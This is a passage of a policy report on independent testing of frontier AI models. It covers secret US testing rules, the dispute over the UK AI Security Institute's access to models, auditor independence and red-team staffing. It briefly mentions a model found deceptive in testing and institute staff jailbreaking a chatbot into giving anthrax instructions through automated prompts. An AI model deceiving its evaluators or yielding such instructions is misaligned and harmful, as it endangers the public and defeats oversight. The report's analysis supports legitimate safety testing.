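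Secret rules make favouritism hard to rule out. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open models, took part in the 4 August meetings where the White House presented the framework. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. These meetings don't show that he obtained the exclusion for open models. Officials may have had other reasons for it, but the public can't read them. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worried that officials might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

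Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration had a record of using regulation to reward some companies and retaliate against others. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

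The government may also be choosing who else can examine a model early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval before admitting partners to Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources dispute that. If the sources are right, an outside security team that wants early access needs approval from both the developer and the administration.

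### When the same agency writes the test and judges the result

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the executive order, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No one with the right expertise outside the process can catch a mistake.

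Suppose the NSA's benchmark measured how well a model exploits software flaws but not how well it deceives people. A model that was average at hacking but as deceptive as Mythos 5 was in AISI's July test might then score below the threshold. The NSA could correctly conclude that the model was not covered and never discover that the benchmark had left out something important. A separate judge would be more likely to ask what the benchmark failed to measure.

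Formally, the NSA shares the job of setting the standard with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency. But the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CISA is therefore poorly placed to challenge the NSA on a technical question. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

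The same agency can sometimes set standards and run the tests without causing a problem. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and writes safety standards. That agency publishes its data, so a manufacturer or a university engineer can argue that a test is badly designed. Combining the roles is more dangerous at the NSA because both the benchmark and the results are classified.

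Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres' staff already work in secure facilities, so they could review a classified benchmark without anyone publishing it. But this review would use up some of the government's 30 days with a model.

### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI answers to British ministers, but most of the models it tests belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House used its influence over those companies to restrict what AISI could test.

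Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly linked the request to that week's launches. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

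The administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. If a new model can find unknown flaws in a power company's software, American officials would want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. A senior official gave Politico another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But in April AISI had Mythos Preview early enough to publish results six days after Anthropic announced it. American testers may have finished first, but AISI can't have waited long.

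A short delay might have done little harm if AISI still had time to run its own tests before release. But if American officials used their full 30 days and the developer released the model the next day, AISI would have no time. Any AISI employee could presumably have bought ordinary access to the products launched on 22 September, but an ordinary account would not include a helpful-only model.

The dispute lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies had not commented. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

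AISI got its access back because a minister had enough influence in Washington, and the next minister may not. A developer's promise of access is also fragile. Anthropic had faced export controls in June, so it had strong reasons to agree when the White House asked it to hold back a model, even if it wanted AISI's help. A British law requiring access could force the company to disobey one of the two governments.

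### Testing and publishing with the developer's permission

Private testers don't answer to Cairncross, but they need the companies' cooperation for any test that goes beyond a customer's account. The terms are often confidential, though the non-profit METR disclosed some of its own in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it.

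OpenAI required this approval because it had shared sensitive information with METR. None of the other reports on METR's website had needed it. Testers with only public access can usually write what they like, but those who see a developer's internal results may have to let the developer read their report first. Deeper access can therefore make a report better informed but less independent.

A developer has a legitimate reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack from a tester's report. But a right to approve the whole report also lets it object to an embarrassing conclusion. METR's disclosure at least let readers take that possibility into account. A better rule would let the developer request only specific deletions, and let the tester state how many were requested and whether they affected the conclusions.

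Some contracts have hidden the developer's involvement. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions written for Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unusually well on the questions. FrontierMath is a benchmark, but a similar clause in a red-teaming contract would keep readers of a favourable report from knowing that the developer had paid for it.

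A tester may also soften her conclusions because she wants to be invited to test the next model. This is hard to measure because testers don't publish what they leave out. Some testers do criticise developers they work for. FAR.AI tests models for developers, yet it published its unflattering results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its head publicly criticised companies' non-disclosure agreements.

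In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, introduced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. It covers the tester's access, the tester's independence from the developer, and how openly both sides report on the work. A shared minimum should strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, because each can point to terms that its peers also expect. Readers can also ask whether a published test met the standard.

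However, AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can choose an evaluator that does not insist on its conditions. A law could prevent this by counting only evaluations that meet such conditions. The EU's Code of Practice asks for qualified independent evaluators, so regulators could use a standard like AEF-1 to decide who counts as independent.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Many proposals would let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty, from an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

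Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient one.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the existing system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one with four changes:

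- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine solid matter in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as you would expect if someone had invented them to avoid attention.

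Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants) compared with plants still under the old system. This was a modest average reduction, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face heavy penalties once the regulator knew their true emissions.

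The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. The researchers introduced the central fund together with random assignment and repeat measurements, so the result doesn't show whether changing who pays would have been enough by itself.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that resembles Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Gujarat's experience suggests that this safeguard is too weak. An auditor can still feel pressure to report favourably, because the client can hire someone else next year.

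Several differences make it hard to predict how large the effect would be in AI. A second engineer who measures the same chimney can expect a similar reading, but two honest teams can get quite different results from the same model if one prepares better instructions and tools for it. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first team may have been careless, less skilled or short of time. A regulator would need full records of both tests to distinguish these explanations from dishonesty.

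Repeat tests also deter cheating less when auditors do few audits. Suppose a regulator rechecks a random fifth of all reports. If an auditor falsifies ten reports, the chance that the regulator rechecks at least one of them is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). For an AI evaluator who examines three models a year and falsifies every report, the chance is only 49%. Because there are so few frontier models, the regulator could instead recheck every report whose result decided whether a model could be released.

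Random assignment requires auditors to be interchangeable, as they were in Gujarat. A specialist in biological weapons can't take over a test of hacking ability, but a regulator could still choose at random among the qualified teams in each subject, or at least stop the developer from choosing its own testers.

AI evaluators may also start out more honest than Gujarat's auditors did. Some are non-profits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. These are reasons to trust particular organisations, but not every firm that might enter the market. If the law required every developer to hire an auditor, new firms would compete for the business, and some would probably learn, as Gujarat's auditors did, that favourable reports help keep clients.

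Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish plants, which helps explain why honest reports led to cleaner air. American officials have no comparable published penalties for a developer whose model does badly in a voluntary test. Honest evaluators would still give the public better information, but developers would have less reason to act on it.

### One captured agency or many excluded researchers

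Political control over a single government tester affects every company it tests. One instruction in June ended most of CAISI's public reporting, regardless of who developed the model. If the officials who gave that instruction also ordered CAISI to ignore a type of risk, the American government might not test for it at all.

When a developer suspends one researcher out of twenty, the other nineteen can keep testing, so the damage is smaller, but it is also harder to notice. The halt at CAISI was reported in a national newspaper and drew a senator's protest 17 days later. A researcher who isn't invited to test the next model may never learn why, and a developer could gradually drop its most persistent critics this way without attracting attention. The researchers are also not fully independent of each other, because one change in a developer's terms could stop all twenty from testing its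 models, though they could still test its competitors' models.

A second government tester should provide a backup, and AISI did publish findings on American models while CAISI could not. If each body had a 20% chance of losing its independence or its access in a given year, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a single decision in Washington could disable both, the chance would be 20%, and the second body would add no protection. September's request brought the actual risk closer to the second case.

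Governments find it harder to selectively cut off researchers who use ordinary public accounts. Researchers with these accounts could have kept testing Opus 5.5 in September, regardless of what the White House asked Anthropic to withhold from AISI. But the accounts would not have preserved their access to Fable in June, when export controls ended public access to it.

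## Why do so many skilled red teamers work inside AI companies?

A testing body that is free to publish still needs people who know how to break a model. People often say that most of these experts work for AI companies, but they usually give no figures. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer and colleagues on California's frontier AI law, says that frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish how many people they employ to attack their own models. A proper comparison would also need staff figures for the EU AI Office and for non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, broken down by the kind of work each person does.

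Some published numbers are too broad to help. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the British industry that checks AI systems employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. That industry includes Apollo Research, but most of its workers presumably never attack a frontier model.

The evidence that skilled red teamers are concentrated in AI companies is therefore indirect. It comes from the size of the public testing bodies, what they pay, and where their senior staff learned the work.

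### Staff and budgets at the public testing bodies

In May 2026 The New York Times put AISI's staff at roughly 100. AISI counts more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. Only some of the technical staff are red teamers, since others build software or run different kinds of tests.

AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. This probably covers several years, because an Associated Press report carried by ABC News implies an annual budget of around $80 million.

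CAISI has much less. According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, of which $10 million, about half a percent, was for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would cover about 43 technical employees, but the real number is probably lower because the centre also has to pay for computing and contractors.

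| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | At most about 43 technical staff (estimate from its budget) |
| Annual budget | About $80 million (estimate) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Top pay below senior leaders | £145,000, about $195,000 | About $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale; special authorities allow more |

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI would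 benefit from more resources, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. In November, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

### Pay and shares

The AI Security Institute's pay is high for the British civil service. Its July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, gives the full pay scale, from £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" of £70,395, added to a base salary of £74,605. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at that level.

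AI companies pay the people they want most far more than AISI does. The New York Times reports that many AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages. If such a package were worth $2 million a year, AISI's top salary would be about a tenth of that. These offers went to people AISI also wanted to hire, so they are weak evidence of what an average red teamer earns at a company.

Shares can widen the pay gap. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early employee with $100,000 of shares could have had as much as $22.5 million on paper. The real gain would be smaller, because a company that raises money issues new shares, so each old share represents less of the company. Somebody who joins in late 2026 can't expect the same growth, but early employees, who have the most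 experience of testing frontier models, have had a strong reason to stay.

Conflict-of-interest rules can make public-sector work expensive even for people who don't need the salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times.

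Some people accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. Lower pay makes recruitment harder, but it hasn't stopped a government from building a strong team of about a hundred. It would be a bigger obstacle for a country that needed a thousand, because it would be harder to find that many people willing to accept less.

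### Computing power and early access

Red teaming increasingly relies on automated attacks, which use a lot of computing power. If one attempt to hijack an AI agent costs ten cents, 100,000 attempts would cost $10,000, ten times the credit that a university researcher can usually get from Anthropic or OpenAI. A company's own red team can use the company's computers, although it competes with other teams for time on them.

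Public testers can buy some of this capacity. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million of its $84 million total. That would pay for many tests of existing models, but it might not pay for training an automated attacker like OpenAI's GPT-Red.

Company red teamers also get more practice. They can attack a model while it is still in training, see how a fix changes its behaviour, and try again the next day. Most outsiders can't use the model until it goes on sale. Even CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress. Without access, its staff couldn't learn how the model hacks, however much they knew about hacking in general.

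The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes for staff by promising recruits "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" and ample computing power on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. In September 2026 the White House interrupted that access for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. If the interruption had lasted longer, the institute could have lost staff as well as test results, because researchers who want to work on the newest models would have had less reason to stay.

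### Knowledge that companies don't publish

According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. More broadly, the Institute for Progress says that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, and that what does become public tends to circulate among experts without reaching government departments.

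This knowledge makes an attacker more efficient. Suppose a company used mostly short English conversations to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A red teamer who knew this would start with long conversations or another language. An outsider could find the same weakness, but might first spend days on attacks that the training already covered. Training details also help explain failures, and without them AISI couldn't confirm its suspicion about the cause of Mythos 5's attack in July.

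People who leave a company take some of this knowledge with them, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, though it goes out of date. Someone who left a developer in 2024 may still have good instincts about how models fail, but she won't know what the company changed in its latest training run.

### Slow hiring, vetting and citizenship

In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help with hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute wanted some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had settled expectations about how an employer would hire them. AISI's process for technical roles is now much like a technology company's, with a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews.

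Security vetting is harder to speed up. The job in the July advertisement requires SC clearance, a common level of British government vetting, and applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The careers page gives a shorter period for SC, usually two years or more. Developed Vetting, which gives access to more sensitive material, usually requires at least ten. A red teamer who had just moved from San Francisco to London would not meet any of these residency requirements.

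Not every role requires vetting, and AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Davies, for example, is American. The United States is more restrictive because it generally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. That excludes many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies, at least from classified tests.

Clearance can also delay people who have already accepted a job. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency was trying to rebuild after the previous year's cuts. These recruits are not AI red teamers, but governments will probably put AI specialists who need clearance through similar checks. A commentary published the next month, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026),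 argued that the government had to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

Reorganisations cause further delay. In July 2026 the new British government decided to disband the department that housed AISI, and members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer quoted by Computer Weekly, expected the change to take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. At that rate, at least one new generation appears while a recruit waits six months for clearance.

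### People who have moved between companies and government

The best-documented moves by technical people are from companies into AISI. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that this was his first government job after ten years in AI, and that people considering a similar move often asked him about it. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer.

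Keeping such people is a separate problem. By November 2026, AISI's careers page listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would leave her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She remained as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute has to replace their full-time work, although none of this shows that its leaders are leaving for AI companies.

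The documented moves towards companies mostly involve politicians and policy experts:

- Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had made numerous decisions in office that affected the AI sector.
- Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In September 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
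- Two of the 18 writers and advisers behind *Trust but Verify* have since joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

These appointments show that companies value people who understand government. They are poor evidence that companies are hiring away many of the red teamers in public bodies, since none of these four people worked as one. Ordinary testers may well be leaving too, but their departures could go unnoticed because Parliament doesn't write letters about junior researchers' new jobs.

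Movement between companies and government can spread skill. A former company researcher can tell a government team which tests are worth running, and a government tester who later joins a company can explain what worries intelligence agencies. Some AISI employees call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Fewer people would join government teams if they couldn't return to industry.

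A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic in two years may hesitate to embarrass it now. She could also bring the company sensitive information, such as what she learned about a competitor's safeguards. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce both risks, but it would make the public job less attractive to someone who could already earn far more elsewhere. The conflict is worse when someone holds both roles at once, as in Clifford's case, because the public body has to exclude that person from some decisions.

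When staff leave often, a small institute also has to spend more time hiring. If 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, the institute has to hire 50 people a year to remain the same size, compared with 25 if they stay for four years.

### Which skills are scarce outside the companies?

People outside AI companies also know how to bypass a released model's safeguards. A lawyer from Melbourne led an open contest, and AISI has broken every system whose safeguards it tested. In May 2026 The New York Times watched four AISI experts obtain instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, using a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts. AISI had better access than most outsiders, but its staff still needed the skill to use it.

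Most experts on the dangers themselves work outside AI companies. Universities and public laboratories employ virologists who can tell whether a set of instructions would work. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, because those departments have the relevant specialists. Intelligence agencies know how to break into well-defended networks, and AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at one of them, GCHQ. Companies have to get such knowledge from outside, as Anthropic did when it worked with the American nuclear weapons agency.

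People who are both good at jailbreaking and expert in a subject such as virology are harder to find, but specialists in each can work together instead, as AISI's attackers and biosecurity experts did when they tested OpenAI's safeguards.

The shortage is mainly in work that needs long experience with unreleased models, such as drawing out a new model's full ability. The Institute for Progress explains that testers have to experiment with the software around a model, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. AISI can do this, but few other outside groups have both the staff and the access. Searching a closed model's internals for hidden behaviour is an even rarer skill, because outside evaluators have had almost no chance to practise it on the largest models.

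| Skill | Where people have it | Scarce outside AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a released model past its safeguards | Open contests, AISI, small specialist firms | No |
| Judging whether a biological, chemical or nuclear answer is dangerous | Universities, public laboratories, government agencies | No, though nuclear work needs clearance |
| Planning realistic attacks on defended networks | Intelligence agencies and security firms | No, though few of these people specialise in AI |
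| Drawing out the full ability of an unreleased model | Developers, AISI and a few other testers | Yes |
| Training automated attackers on a large scale | Mainly developers | Yes, largely because of the computing cost |
| Finding hidden behaviour inside a closed frontier model | Developers | Yes; even there the methods are immature |

Higher public salaries would help with the first three skills, because a government could hire more people who already have them. They would help less with the last three, because developers decide who gets to practise with a frontier model's internals. A government could match Anthropic's pay and still employ researchers who had never had that access.

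## How can red-teaming skill be built up outside AI companies?

Governments have many applicants for related work. Graham (2026) described one example in July, in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*. More than 3,700 people applied for a fellowship in AI policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Few of these applicants are likely to have tested an unreleased frontier model, so governments also need to give new recruits that experience.

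### Hiring into government

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition. Under the usual rules, AISI could not hire as fast as AI companies, which often take a candidate from application to first day in a week. The Civil Service Commission can grant exceptions, and it piloted a new kind for AISI, called Class Approvals. Each lets AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided the type of role and the selection process stay within agreed limits. The Commission monitors the hires, and it allowed more exceptions as AISI's reporting improved. It has since extended the approach to other public bodies.

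The AI Security Institute (AISI) also hires technical staff outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs, according to its open call for applicants, *Expression of Interest*. Even at the lowest advertised level, £65,000 to £75,000, the base salary is only £39,850 and a technical allowance makes up the rest. Pension contributions depend only on base salary, so AISI pays about half as much towards the pensions of its best-paid staff as it would if the allowance counted.

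AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The Commission does not report how many of these staff were hired through the exceptions, so the faster hiring may explain only part of these results. Hiring without open competition can also favour people the institute already knows.

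The American equivalent is broader and less closely related to AI testing. President Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 60 days to expand the cybersecurity branch of the US Tech Force, a programme that brings mostly early-career technologists into government for two years. The administration launched the programme in December 2025, after pushing out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026). Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) puts most recruits' pay at about $130,000 to $195,000.

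Tech Force had almost 10,000 applicants for about 1,000 places by March 2026, Federal News Network (2026) reported. By May, agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed the delays on lengthy onboarding and federal hiring's preference for veterans. If agencies keep adding people at the June-to-November rate, Tech Force will reach 1,000 around May 2027.

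Few of the 500 are likely to be red teaming AI models, since OPM describes the cybersecurity job as protecting federal systems and infrastructure. Two years of this work will teach someone how attackers break into networks, which would help her design a realistic cyber test for a model. She would still need to learn how to draw out the model's full ability, and her term would end just as she became useful as a red teamer.

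### What a 30-person team would cost

Anyone planning a new American testing team could make a rough budget from the Institute for Progress's published assumptions about CAISI's needs. The institute estimates $350,000 per employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It applies this rate to everyone, so it overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

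| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people at $350,000 each | $10.5 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $1.05 million |
| Contractors | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $1.16 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $0.92 million |
| Total | | $13.6 million |

A team of this size would cost over a third more than the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year. With its loan, CAISI had about $15 million, so the team would leave $1.4 million for its other work, including standards. The same team would take up about a sixth of AISI's estimated annual budget.

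The computing budget is probably too low. If the team ran 20 evaluations a year, it could spend about $46,000 on computing for each. AISI and Irregular found that testers need large token budgets to measure recent models' cyber abilities, and AISI later showed that raising the token limit changes the results. Spending five times as much on computing would bring the total budget to $17.3 million. A developer could provide free credits instead, but the team would then depend on the company whose model it was testing.

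### Federal research centres

The United States already has laboratories with security-cleared staff and secure computers in its federally funded research and development centres. These are independent institutions, usually run by universities or non-profits, that work mainly for a government sponsor. In the Federation of American Scientists' October memo, Mingyan Liu proposes using the centres as testers and names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

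Liu chose them partly because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. They also already do classified cyber work for the agencies that Trump's order puts in charge of testing. She doubts that CAISI has enough staff to assess each of the expected models within 30 days.

Under her plan, a developer would volunteer a model and give one of the centres access to it. The Defense Department would pay for the work through an existing contract. The centre would test the model on an isolated network and report that the model exceeded the classified threshold, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

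Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. She expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start, so each would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million once the centres were running. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres. Liu calls the staffing figures hypothetical because the department does not publish how much effort similar projects take.

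However, an earlier Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, casts doubt on whether these centres have the right skills. It says that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence, not on the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models, and recommends a new centre under the Commerce Department. A small centre would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example of a larger one is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

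A new centre could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish, which might attract people who dislike the secrecy of company work. It would have to compete with AI companies, which often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most federal employees and senior researchers at least five times that cap. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. Existing laboratories could start sooner, particularly on classified hacking tests, but their staff would have to learn much of the AI work on the job. Before committing to the full cost, the government could run the one-year pilot Liu suggests to see whether they can learn it.

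Liu acknowledges that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has raised concerns about weak oversight of these centres, contracts awarded without competition, and centres drifting beyond their original purpose.

### Borrowing staff from companies

A government can also borrow people who already have the experience. Besides hiring recruits, Tech Force takes engineering managers on leave from partner companies. OPM's initial list of partners included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google's public-sector business. The managers become full-time government employees and can keep their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

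Technology companies usually pay staff partly in shares that arrive in instalments, and people who leave lose the instalments still to come. That could make a government job cost far more than the cut in salary. Federal law also forbids outside pay for government work. In the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), government lawyers concluded that employees on unpaid leave can generally keep receiving shares their company had already awarded them. They assumed that:

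- the company awarded the shares before any discussion of government service, and does not intend them as payment for it;
- the employee works on specific technical projects and does not make policy;
- the employee stays out of any matter affecting the company she came from.

The opinion covers large, publicly traded companies with standard pay packages and does not address start-ups. It also suggests that a company with unusually close ties to an agency might avoid sending staff there, although the law does not require this.

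The rule that borrowed red teamers must stay out of matters involving their own company would greatly limit what they could do. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, which she knows best. Testing Anthropic's models would also be awkward, because a bad result could delay a competitor and raise the value of her OpenAI shares. She would face fewer conflicts of interest if she built testing software, trained permanent staff, or tested open-weight models from companies that don't compete closely with OpenAI.

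Public bodies can lend staff to each other with fewer conflicts of interest. The agreement that AISI and its American counterpart signed in April 2024 provided for exchanges of experts. Such exchanges spread what government testers know but don't bring in knowledge of how companies train their models.

### Fellowships, universities and grants

Fellowships turn people with general technical skills into AI safety researchers. One of the largest, the American programme MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months and had trained more than 400 people by late 2025. Its former participants include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and others have joined AISI and METR. But many have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government that funds fellowships may be training staff for those companies. The government could require fellows to work in public service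 for a time afterwards, as the American CyberCorps programme does in return for university scholarships. OPM already recruits CyberCorps students for Tech Force.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) supports outside researchers through three main funds. Its Systemic Safety programme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The largest, The Alignment Project, offers up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 the UK government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries and said OpenAI had provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. These totals don't show how many people learned to test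 models or where they went afterwards.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a member of AISI's research staff helps shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund improve their proposals, and AISI sometimes provides computing as well as money. The stages from application to start take roughly three months in total. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, which is harder for a small non-profit than for a large university.

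At AISI's lowest pay level, two researchers would cost about £163,000 a year, including pensions. A full £200,000 grant would leave £37,000 for computing and everything else. The grant could pay for a careful study of one safeguard, but not for a team that tests every new model.

University groups can use open-weight models to practise skills they cannot use on closed ones. A student can fine-tune such a model, search its activations for hidden behaviour and remove its safeguards without asking anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The student would therefore have a fairly capable model to practise on, but would learn less about the filters and account monitoring that protect a commercial product.

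### Free testing software

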